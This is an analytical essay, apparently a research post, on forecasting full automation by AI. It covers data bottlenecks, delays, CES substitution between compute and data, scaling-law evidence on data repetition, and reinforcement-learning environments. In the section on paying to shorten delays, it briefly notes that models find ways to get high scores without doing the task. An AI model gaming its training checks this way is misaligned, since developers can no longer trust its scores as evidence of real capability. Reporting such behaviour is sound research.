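Takeoff length also reflects only part of the delay. If every task waits two years for data, 20% and 100% automation both come two years later, and takeoff stays the same length. Davidson's 30% covers only the extra time that late tasks need compared with early ones.

Forethought's estimate applies after a software intelligence explosion, when Forethought expects AI to learn from as little data as people do. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Doing this for 1,000 jobs would take a million people. For comparison, DePue says that one data company, Mercor, has a few million experts under contract.

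However, 300 years of experience recorded from 1,000 people over four months differs from several long careers, because it doesn't include how their decisions turned out after the four months ended. Loan officers, for example, learn from loans that go bad in the third year, and recording more loan officers doesn't shorten that wait. A bank's old files can help if they contain both the outcome and the reasons for the original decision, but people tend not to write down their reasons.

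Forethought expects skills specific to one role to take longer, since AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, like an apprentice. It guesses that, where firms compete, AI will be able to take over most of the work within a year after the software intelligence explosion. A year is a plausible delay for a typical task, but full automation depends on the last task to be automated. Tax offices and courts have no competitors, so they can be slow to share data without losing business. Using one year for every L_i would therefore apply Forethought's estimate to cases it leaves out.

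DePue expects data to matter much more. DePue thinks today's training methods are good enough for most valuable work, given more compute and modest improvements in algorithms, and that AI would be as good at accounting or legal advice as it is at programming if developers had equally good data. The speed of automation would then depend directly on how fast developers collect data. In the formula, L_i would determine almost every date and T_i would hardly matter, so extrapolating compute would be a poor way to forecast automation.

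DePue also expects physical work to lag by about three years, but doesn't explain the estimate. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* fairly criticizes such predictions for mentioning data bottlenecks in robotics without specifying which problems need to be solved. The three-year lag still matters for the full-automation date, because Davidson's cognitive tasks include the decisions that guide a plumber's hands, and data on those decisions is some of the hardest to collect.

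Reed gives the longest estimate, in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026). Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. Developers would need months of this before they could start training. Their first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use an unfamiliar kind of data. Reed thinks such obstacles would lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Davidson, who now works at Forethought, is more optimistic about data shortages in general, and told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way."

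Reed and Forethought both think that useful recordings would take months, but they disagree more about what happens afterwards. Forethought expects a learning algorithm that can cope with messy recordings, much as a human apprentice copes with a messy workplace, while Reed expects several rounds of failure. Experience so far supports Reed, at least for current methods. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI companies, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that hurrying it produces "slop". Self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because each round of learning on real roads has to be safe. But Forethought is describing a much better algorithm than anyone has now, so today's failures are only weak evidence against its claim.

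### Paying to shorten a delay

A fixed delay does not account for developers finishing sooner by spending more. According to Reed, one engineer at the company Mechanize spends a week building an environment around a single failure observed in a leading model. If a domain needs 1,000 such environments, 100 engineers can build them in ten weeks, and 1,000 engineers could in principle build them in one.

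In practice, adding people helps less than this. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and it takes many rounds of revision to stop them. The delay is therefore better written as

L = W / N + n × r

where W is the amount of work in engineer-weeks, N is the number of engineers, n is the number of rounds of testing and r is the length of each round in weeks. Money can increase N, but if a domain needs three rounds of two months each, the delay will be at least six months on any budget. Forecasters who believe Reed should expect a large n, and those who believe Davidson should expect developers to find ways of reducing it.

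The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Epoch AI still doubts that companies can shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown, and says there is little evidence on how much extra spending would shorten them.

Paying to shorten delays matters most for the last tasks, which also set the full-automation date. DePue points out that a dataset that improves AI by one percentage point can be worth a very high price if it takes AI from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. Once only a few domains remain, developers will have a strong reason to concentrate their money and engineers on them. A forecaster who bases every delay on today's pace will probably overestimate the delays in those domains, and since F is a maximum, the full error carries over to the full-automation date.

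The treatment also ignores ways that compute could make up for missing data. Once S_i + G_i is later than T_i, a training run ten times larger brings T_i forward but leaves the forecast date unchanged. In practice, a larger model might learn the task from fewer examples or transfer more from neighbouring domains, and developers could use the extra compute to generate synthetic data. Reed replies that better use of data doesn't help if there is no relevant data at all. He is right about that case, and a delay describes it well. But few tasks are so isolated that nothing in medicine, law or programming helps with them, and for the rest a fixed delay wrongly assumes that relevant data is missing when it is only scarce.

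### When data holders refuse

A refusal to share data might last a year or forever. Unlike a refusal to use AI, it can delay the full-automation date. For example, if every hospital withholds its records, a system that can do the work may never exist.

Companies have good reasons to refuse. Forethought notes that their data often sets them apart from competitors, who could soon buy an AI trained on it. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data. Some companies also keep AI agents out of their services. Amazon has blocked most agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

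Forethought still expects most of these refusals to end. An AI trained on a company's data could be worth far more to the whole economy than the data is to the company, so the developer could offer more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps paid in the developer's shares. Alternatively, the developer could train an AI that works only for that company, so that the company keeps its advantage. Forethought finds the second deal more convincing, though it concedes that AI would learn more slowly this way than from many companies' pooled data. Either deal could fail because executives want to keep running their business, employees resist training their replacements, or the company doesn't trust the developer to keep its word. In a competitive industry, one company that accepts a deal puts pressure on the others to accept too.

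The number of organisations doing the same work also affects whether a refusal holds up full automation. Thousands of firms handle insurance claims, and a developer needs data from only some of them. If they all refused, the developer could buy an insurer, as DePue suggests, or enter the industry itself, as Reed suggests. The refusal would then delay automation by the time it takes to acquire a company and record its work. Neither option works for a tax authority or an intelligence service, which is not for sale and has no rival in the same country.

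If such an organisation never gives in and AI can't learn its work any other way, L_i is infinite for those tasks, and so is F. Using a large number instead, such as 20 years, would hide the difference between a slow negotiation and a permanent refusal. A forecast is more informative if it gives the probability that some tasks stay closed permanently, along with a date for full automation if none do.

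## Data and environments as inputs that compute can partly replace

When data is scarce but not missing, a larger training run may get more out of it. The "FLOP-data gap" in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy would allow for this, because developers could cross it with either compute or data. *GATE*'s plans for future work similarly include adding data as a "complementary input" alongside compute to see whether automation slows noticeably. Epoch AI expects data to matter most for tasks that involve physical experiments or acting in the real world, where it is expensive to gather.

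Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI built the extension. Economists have since written models that include data, but these don't forecast a date for full automation. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combines data and compute in a CES function to study competition between AI companies. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats data, training steps and model size as separate inputs, and uses them to calculate how much of a task a firm should automate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. Data is an input to AI's capabilities in their model, but they list the strength of its effect among the quantities that still need estimating. Farboodi and colleagues give data the largest role, since they assume compute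 is so plentiful that only data limits what AI can do.

A forecaster who wants to trade data against compute therefore has to put the pieces together.

### The function

Let *C* be the effective compute of the largest training run and *D* the data and environments available for a task. The CES function combines them into a single training input, *Y*:

Y = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The forecaster then compares *Y*, instead of *C*, with the task's threshold.

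*C* is in FLOP, so *D* needs a comparable unit. One convenient unit is the size of the largest training run that the data can support without limiting it. *D* is then 1e32 if a developer has all the data that a run of 1e32 effective FLOP could use well. When *C* and *D* are equal, *Y* equals both, so Davidson's thresholds keep their meaning. If the amount of data needed grows with the square root of effective compute, ten times as many examples make *D* 100 times larger.

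As σ approaches 0, *Y* becomes whichever of *C* and *D* is smaller. *AI overhangs depend on whether algorithms compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this case to a clothing workshop with five workers and five sewing machines, where a sixth machine adds no output. When σ is 1, the function becomes C^α × D^(1−α), and growth in *Y* is a weighted average of growth in the two inputs. As σ approaches infinity, the function becomes α × C + (1 − α) × D, and either input can fully replace the other.

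Suppose compute grows by 4 OOMs, Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap, while data grows by only 2. The results below assume that *C* and *D* start equal and have equal weights.

| σ | Growth in combined input | Effect of a further 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100-fold | None |
| 0.5 | 200-fold | 0.01% |
| 0.83 | 600-fold | 0.28% |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 0.50% |
| 2 | 3,000-fold | 0.91% |
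| Infinite | 5,000-fold | 0.99% |

Even with perfect substitution, the combined input falls short of 10,000-fold, because half the weight is on data.

If developers get no new data, σ determines whether they can close the gap. Raising *Y* by 4 OOMs takes 4.6 OOMs of extra compute at σ = 2 and 8 at σ = 1. At σ = 0.83, even unlimited compute raises *Y* only 32-fold, and at σ = 0.5 it only doubles *Y*. Taken literally, the two proposals disagree, because compute alone can close a gap of any size only if σ is at least 1, while economists usually call inputs complements when σ is below 1. Davidson and Epoch AI probably didn't mean their wording to be this exact.

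Zhang and Zhang argue that σ is below 1 and set ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. They start from scaling laws, formulas for how a model's prediction errors shrink as its inputs grow. In the law they use, compute and data each remove a separate part of the error, so with a fixed dataset, the part due to limited data remains however much compute the developer adds. This is a good reason to put σ below 1 when the dataset is fixed, but it doesn't support 0.83 in particular, because every value below 1 implies such a limit. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, where extra compute produces new attempts to learn from, so the dataset isn't fixed.

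The LessWrong post also concludes that the inputs are complements, based on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law. Its author judged this from a graph without calculating σ. However, Chinchilla's formula trades data against model size, not compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so σ between data and model size is not the same as σ between data and compute.

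### Which input sets the pace

The growth rate of the combined input is

g_Y = s × g_C + (1 − s) × g_D

where g_C and g_D are the growth rates of compute and data, and

s = α × C^ρ / (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × D^ρ)

This *s* is the table's last column, expressed as a fraction. If compute grows faster than data indefinitely, the result depends on σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks relative to D^ρ, *s* falls towards 0, and growth in *Y* slows to the growth rate of data. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so *s* rises towards 1 and *Y* eventually grows as fast as compute. If both inputs grow at the same rate from an equal start, σ makes no difference to *Y*.

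The forecast may end before the long run arrives. In the example, compute's share of growth starts at 50%. By the time compute has grown by 4 OOMs, its share has dropped to 1% if σ is 0.5, so growth depends almost entirely on data. If σ is 0.83, the share is still 28%. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 have opposite long-run results, but over these 4 OOMs their growth differs by less than a factor of two, at about 750-fold and 1,270-fold. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes growth nearly four times as large. For a forecast of this length, whether σ is far below 1 matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

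Developers also partly choose how fast data grows. At σ = 0.5, once compute is 100 times ahead, a further 1% of data raises the combined input 100 times as much as a further 1% of compute. Developers would then have a very strong reason to move money from chips to data, so their spending is some evidence about σ. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, or just one company's revenue, and the extra money pays for more data and compute. In the CES function, raising both inputs by 1% always raises the combined input by 1%, so if revenue raised data and compute in equal proportion, this loop would be just as strong at a low σ as at a high one.

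A forecaster who takes g_D from past trends may therefore make data look like a tighter limit than it is. The more relevant figure is how fast developers could expand data if it were the bottleneck. This could still be slow for some kinds of data, such as loan outcomes, because spending more money doesn't make loans come due sooner.

### Why this differs from a delay

A fixed delay adds the same number of years however far AI has to go, but when σ is low, every OOM takes longer. If the combined input has to grow by *N* OOMs, and the growth rates are in OOMs per year, a delay of *L* years gives

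N / g_C + L

while σ near 0, with data growing more slowly than compute, gives

N / g_D

Suppose compute grows by half an OOM a year and data by a quarter, and the alternative to low substitution is a five-year delay. One OOM then takes four years with low substitution and seven with the delay. Four OOMs take 16 and 13 years, and eight take 32 and 21. Low substitution therefore lengthens forecasts most when full automation is still many OOMs away, while the delay matters more to someone who believes today's models are nearly there.

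The delay that grows with scale, borrowed from Epoch AI's work on lead times, falls in between. If each OOM requires two years of compute growth and adds one year of waiting, it takes three years in total, the same as when σ is near 0 and data grows by a third of an OOM a year.

Low substitution also weakens the acceleration from AI. In the median of Davidson's simulations, software takes 2.9 years to double when full automation is ten years away, but 0.2 years when it is one year away. Hardware speeds up almost as much. If σ is near 0 and data doesn't accelerate too, this rapid growth in effective compute achieves almost nothing. The growth may also come later than forecast, because the AI that was supposed to do the research needs data as well. A fixed delay that affects only domains outside AI research doesn't slow this growth.

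A low σ can make progress sudden as well as slow. The LessWrong post points out that an overhang, a surplus of one input that can't be put to use without more of another, makes sense only when the inputs are complements. Suppose effective compute has reached 1e36 FLOP, but data is sufficient only for 1e33, and σ is near 0. AI is then only 1 OOM past Davidson's 20% mark. If a new algorithm made the same data sufficient for a run of 1e36, AI would pass all the remaining thresholds at once. A delay can also end abruptly, but usually in one domain at a time, whereas a more sample-efficient algorithm could help in nearly all domains.

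### Other elasticities called σ

Two other elasticities in this literature are written with the same letter as the elasticity between data and compute in training. Published values for those two are easier to find, but neither can replace the data-compute elasticity.

The elasticity between tasks in the economy measures how far more work on some tasks makes up for less on others. Davidson's value is two thirds, and *GATE*'s default is about 0.6, which Epoch AI derived from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy. This elasticity helps determine how much output rises once AI can do part of the work, but it doesn't measure what it takes to train AI to do the rest. *GATE* lets users set it as high as 0.83. Zhang and Zhang chose the same value for the elasticity between data and compute, but the two figures are unrelated.

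Confusing these elasticities can even reverse a conclusion. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, σ is the elasticity between tasks. If data on one task is no help with any other, they find that AI eventually takes over all tasks when

σ ≤ 1/η

where η is the exponent that governs diminishing returns to data. With η at 0.5, σ can be as high as 2. Poor substitution helps here because the economy keeps needing every task, so data on every task keeps accumulating. When tasks can easily replace one another, production may drift towards those that already have plenty of data, and AI may never learn the others. A low σ between tasks therefore favours full automation in the long run, while a low σ between data and compute slows it down.

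Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human labour and compute in AI research, which affects how fast algorithms improve. They based their estimates on how AI companies' use of each had changed with wages and the price of compute. When they counted all research compute, σ was 2.58, so researchers and compute were close substitutes. When they counted how many experiments at the scale of the newest models the compute could run, σ was −0.10. A CES function doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is within the margin of error of zero, and a value of zero would mean no substitution.

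Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It interprets the limited evidence as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but says it is unclear whether they do.

This elasticity affects how quickly *C* grows, while the elasticity between data and compute affects how much a given *C* achieves with a given *D*. Both could be low at once. Whitfill and Wu's results also show that estimates of substitutability can depend heavily on measurement. Changing how they counted compute was enough to turn close substitutes into strict complements, and data is much harder to count than compute.

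### Problems with a single value

Data comes as words of text, worked examples, hours of recordings and environments, and there is no standard way to convert between them. A thousand environments that a model already solves may be less useful for training than ten that it sometimes fails. Measuring *D* by the size of the training run it can support avoids this problem in theory, but someone then has to work out that size for each collection of data, and it changes whenever algorithms improve.

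Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and others that most algorithmic progress lets models get more from the same data, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. If this is right, *D* can grow even if no one collects more data. But Davidson's software term already credits all algorithmic progress to compute, so a forecaster who adds *D* has to move data's share of that progress, including any gains from better datasets, out of that term.

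The value of σ probably differs between domains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the data constraint varies substantially across them. Compute can replace much new data in programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, but not in social work, where it can't. The forecast therefore needs a separate *D* and σ for each domain, and one *C* shared by all of them. Full automation still comes only when the last domain is automated, so an average σ for the whole economy would give too early a date, as an average delay would.

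σ could also change over time. It could rise as AI learns to build good environments, because compute could then produce something close to new data. It could fall as a developer moves further from the usual mix of inputs. *GATE*'s trade-off between training and inference compute shows how to model such a fall. Epoch AI caps the trade-off because most individual techniques can shift only 1 or 2 OOMs from one to the other, and combinations rarely shift more than a few. A forecaster could similarly let compute replace data for the first 2 OOMs, say, and not beyond.

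A value of σ estimated from easier work may also not hold for the hardest work. Li and colleagues find that in computer vision, good accuracy can be fairly cheap while near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive. Data, training steps and model size all have diminishing returns. The date of full automation depends on those last, expensive gains in accuracy, at least for tasks where mistakes are costly.

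The most serious problem is that one σ has to describe both having little data and having none. If *D* is zero and σ is 1 or less, *Y* is zero however large the training run. If σ is 2 and the weights are equal, *Y* is a quarter of *C*, so a developer with no relevant data would need only four times the usual compute. That can't be right for an insurer's unwritten rules about which claims to investigate, since a model that has never encountered the rules can't learn them by training longer on other data. σ should be close to 0 when the relevant data is missing, but it could be much higher when the data is only scarce, because a developer with a thousand examples of claims handling can train a larger model on them or generate variations.

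Data on neighbouring tasks blurs the line between little and none. Farboodi and colleagues define the effective data for a task as a weighted sum of the data on all tasks:

D_i = Σ w_ij × D_j

where w_ij measures how much data on task j helps with task i. A task that nobody has recorded can then still have some effective data. They cite evidence that training a model on one classification task improves it at others of the same kind, with more mixed results across different kinds. The weights are fixed in their model, but if larger models transfer more between tasks, compute would raise the weights and so make up for some missing coverage after all.

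A forecaster can allow for this by combining a delay with a CES function. The delay lasts until a developer has enough examples of a new skill to start training on it, and the CES function applies from then on. Farboodi and colleagues call the early stage a "cold start" and suspect that paying experts to label data, or better ways of recording people at work, will eventually overcome it. The delay only has to cover the first useful batch of data, so it should be shorter than one that covers the whole collection. If an insurer needs four months to record its first thousand claims and three years to record enough for today's training methods, the delay is four months, and σ determines how much of the remaining wait a larger training run can save.

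## Measured trade-offs between compute and data in training

A forecaster who uses a CES function needs a value for σ, and scaling laws are the obvious source. Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a formula to the results. The usual formulas imply that σ for compute and data is below 1. They also imply that making up for a moderate shortage of data takes much less extra compute than a simple CES function would predict.

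### From a scaling law to an elasticity

DeepMind's Chinchilla law has the form

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. The other two terms are the errors from having too small a model and too little data.

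Raising *N* by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of n = αA/N^α, and raising *D* by 1% lowers it by about 1% of d = βB/D^β. If the loss stays constant while one input replaces the other, the standard definition of the elasticity gives

σ(N, D) = (n + d) / ((1 + β) × n + (1 + α) × d)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, always lies between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 + β). Both exponents are positive, so σ is below 1 whatever the other constants are. The formula therefore assumes that the inputs are complements, and the evidence for this is only as good as the formula's fit.

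To get from model size to compute, a forecaster can use C ≈ 6ND, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Replacing *N* with C/(6D) gives

loss = E + A × (6D/C)^α + B / D^β

An extra 1% of data, with compute unchanged, now lowers the loss by only 1% of d − n. As long as *d* is larger than *n*, the elasticity is

σ(C, D) = 1 / (1 + α + (α + β) × n / (d − n))

When a developer has divided compute between model size and data as efficiently as possible, *n* equals *d* and σ is 0. The developer can still give up a little data at that point for almost no extra compute. The elasticity measures how quickly the compute needed to replace each unit of data rises, and here that amount starts from zero. As data gets scarcer, σ rises towards 1/(1 + α).

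### The cost of halving the data

The constants that DeepMind first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. They found that the published formula fitted those runs badly, partly because DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

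loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the corrected fit, limited model size adds 0.081 to its loss and limited data adds 0.075. With half the tokens, the data term rises to 0.097, so the size term has to fall to 0.060 to keep the loss the same. That requires a model 2.4 times larger, but because it trains on half as many tokens, the run needs only 22% more compute. These figures reflect the methods of 2022, so they are better as a worked example than as a guide to current models.

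The same calculation gives very different answers for larger shortages.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Compute, relative to the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 |
| 350 billion | 1 trillion | 3.7 |
| 280 billion | 3.4 trillion | 10 |
| 200 billion | 600 trillion | 1,200 |
| 188 billion or fewer | No size is enough | No amount is enough |

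The last row shows the minimum amount of data, about 188 billion tokens, or 13% of the original. At that point the data term alone uses up the whole allowance, so even an infinitely large model would only just reach the target loss.

In this example, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and data is about 0.42 at half the data and 0.63 at a quarter, and it never exceeds 0.74. A CES forecast might instead measure data by the size of the training run it can support. σ is then 0.54 at half the data and 0.69 at a quarter, with the same upper limit.

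A CES function with equal weights and Zhang and Zhang's σ of 0.83 has a similar floor, at about 18% of the data. But with half the data, it requires about seven times the compute, while the scaling law requires only 22% more. A forecaster who chose σ to match the floor would greatly exaggerate the extra compute needed to make up for a mild data shortage, so the scaling law's formula would be a better choice than a CES approximation.

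The law also limits how much extra compute can help without new data. A developer who has enough data for one efficient run, and then gets unlimited compute, can at best match an efficient run with about 56 times the compute of the first. That is less than 2 orders of magnitude, while Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is 4.

These results depend on the fitted constants. With DeepMind's original constants, halving the data would require 90% more compute instead of 22%, and the minimum amount of data would be 270 billion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) offers some reassurance, since the fitted constants barely change across three ways of counting the models' parameters.

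More seriously, the law fits worst when data is very scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were far higher than the formula predicts. The trillion-parameter model in the table would have 0.35 tokens per parameter. The lower rows and the floor therefore extrapolate into a region where the law has already failed, and they probably understate the compute needed to replace data for a model that reads each token once.

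### Reading the same data again

Developers who run short of text can also train on it more than once, with each pass through the data called an epoch. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. Repeated data was almost as good as the same amount of fresh data for up to about four epochs. They proposed that the value of repeats then decays exponentially, so the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling.

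Their formula can't describe overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it. In their simplest version,

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of extra epochs, and *P* measures how badly a given training method overfits. Repeats still count as data, but they do more damage when the model is large for its dataset.

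Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using each law to choose a model size and number of epochs for the same data and compute, then training both models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. Their model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the other. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

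Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size trained only on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

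Repeating data greatly reduces the extra compute needed in the Chinchilla example. Suppose a developer trains on 350 billion tokens four times, and each repeated token counts as half a fresh one. The dataset is then equivalent to 875 billion fresh tokens. A model with about 120 billion parameters would match the original loss with 1.7 times the original compute, compared with 3.7 times for a single epoch. This estimate is rough because it applies results from small models to one that is hundreds of times larger.

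Repeating data still helps only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula predicts that loss is lowest when a model with 164 million parameters trains for 5.3 epochs. This run uses roughly 40 times the compute of an efficient single epoch on the same text. Within the range of models they studied, using more compute than this raises the loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and epochs.

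The limit also varies by type of text. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on separate sources for 16 epochs, the code model's loss ended well above its minimum, while the book model's loss had not started to rise. Code is more repetitive, so models may gain less from training on it again.

The more relevant case for automation forecasts may be a small specialised collection repeated within a much larger dataset. Chai and Xiong drew half of the training text from a subset that they repeated eight times. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this raised the loss by 0.022 bits per byte for web text and 0.027 for code. Repeating the subset only twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 at any model size they tried. These increases are several times smaller than their formula for repeating a whole dataset implies. A developer with a modest collection of insurance claims could therefore probably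 reuse it a few times with little increase in loss, as long as most of the training data is fresh.

### Ample compute and a fixed dataset

The point at which more compute stops helping depends partly on technique. Chai and Xiong didn't use weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues compared a standard amount of weight decay with ten times as much, on 250 million unique tokens. Doubling compute from 5e18 to 1e19 FLOP raised perplexity slightly with the standard amount, from 22.9 to 23.1, but lowered it from 21.7 to 20.3 with the larger amount.

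In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) sought the best possible result from a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training, the stage in which models learn to predict text, grows fourfold a year. They simulated the resulting data shortage by limiting the training data to 200 million tokens.

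With standard methods, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse, and the best loss was about 3.75. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, using about 30 times the usual amount for the largest models. The loss then kept falling as models grew, towards a limit of 3.43. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, did better still. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of unlimited models, each of unlimited size, would reach 3.17.

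The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. If the need for data grows with the square root of compute, this is equivalent to having enough data for a run with 27 times as much compute, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude more. The 5.17 figure is partly extrapolated. The best ensemble actually trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to using 3.75 times as much data.

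That ensemble used far more compute than is efficient for its dataset. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens suit a model with 10 million parameters. The five models together have 700 times as many parameters, and repeated epochs raise the compute to several thousand times that of an efficient single run. However, the finished system can be smaller. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight smaller models to generate text for training a single model an eighth of the ensemble's size, which kept 83% of the improvement.

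In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But updating the model after smaller batches of examples had already raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, without more data or more passes through the data. The model trained on the full dataset didn't get the same tuning, so the 17.5-fold figure overstates how much data the extra compute replaced.

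These results show that the data floor can change when training methods improve. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that the newer scaling laws give poor recommendations because researchers usually keep settings such as weight decay the same for models of every size. Taking σ from one set of experiments and holding it fixed until 2040 would therefore be a mistake.

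### Elasticities for image recognition

Li and colleagues are unusual in reporting elasticities of substitution themselves. They fine-tuned an image recognition model, which means they trained an already capable model further on a specific task. They varied the number of categories (2, 10, 100 or 500), the number of images per category (13 to 1,300) and the model size (four sizes, up to 88 million parameters). They recorded results at different numbers of training steps, which gave them 4,000 observations.

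Unlike Chinchilla's, their scaling law separates the effect of more data from the effect of training longer on the same data. With two categories, they report an elasticity of 0.98 between data and training steps, so 1% more of one input would make up for roughly 1% less of the other. With 1,000 categories, which is beyond the range they tested, the elasticity is 0.67. They conclude that compute and data become harder to substitute for each other as tasks become more complex.

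The formulas printed in the paper's appendix are inverted, so they can only give values above 1. The reported elasticities are the reciprocals, which are all below 1 and follow the usual convention. The formulas also multiply by powers of the inputs where they should divide. Deriving the elasticities directly from the fitted scaling law changes some of them considerably.

| Elasticity | 2 categories, reported | 2 categories, corrected | 1,000 categories, reported | 1,000 categories, corrected |
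|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and training steps | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Data and model size | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The decline with complexity remains for training steps but almost disappears for model size. Even the corrected values for two categories are doubtful, because Li and colleagues calculate them for 100,000 images, while their experiments with two categories used at most 2,600. They also acknowledge that their formula forces every elasticity to be below 1. Still, most of the corrected values are close to the upper limit of 0.74 from the Chinchilla fit, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess when data is already scarce.

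### More environments or more practice in each

In reinforcement learning, a developer can spend extra compute on more attempts in the same environments, or build new ones. The best evidence that new ones matter comes from *RLVE* (2025), which trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments that pose problems a computer can check, keeping the rest of the setup the same. When tested on 50 other environments, every model did better after training on a larger collection, so more practice in a few environments didn't make up for a lack of variety.

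*CUA-Gym* (2026) tests separately how the number of environments and the number of recordings affect models trained to use a computer. In this experiment, the models learned by copying a stronger model's recorded attempts. The researchers compared 3,000 recordings from 10 environments, 3,000 from 80, and 6,000 from 80. Models did better with more environments and with more recordings. The 6,000-recording set beat the 10-environment set with a quarter as many recordings per environment, though it had twice as many in total.

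Variety can make up for having fewer problems. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic programming problems from four kinds of environment did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. It was also more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts.

It is less clear how quickly the gains shrink. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that performance tends to rise by a similar amount with each doubling of the number of environments, but soon levels off if the new ones are too similar. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

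More environments can also make a model worse. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes training models that work with images and text on up to 160 environments. Each environment came with 256 training samples, so total training grew with the number of environments. The success rate in the training environments peaked at 66% with 40 environments and fell to 42% with 160. In unfamiliar environments, it peaked at 36% with 60 and fell to 24% with 160. The decline might be due to a poor choice of environments or to skills that interfere with one another, but it can't be due to less practice in each environment.

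These experiments don't give a value for σ. To estimate one, researchers would need to vary both the number of environments and the compute spent on each over a wide range, and find which combinations produce equally good models. Until they do, forecasters have little basis for a precise number, but they should assume that repeated practice is a poor substitute for variety.

### Skills missing from the data

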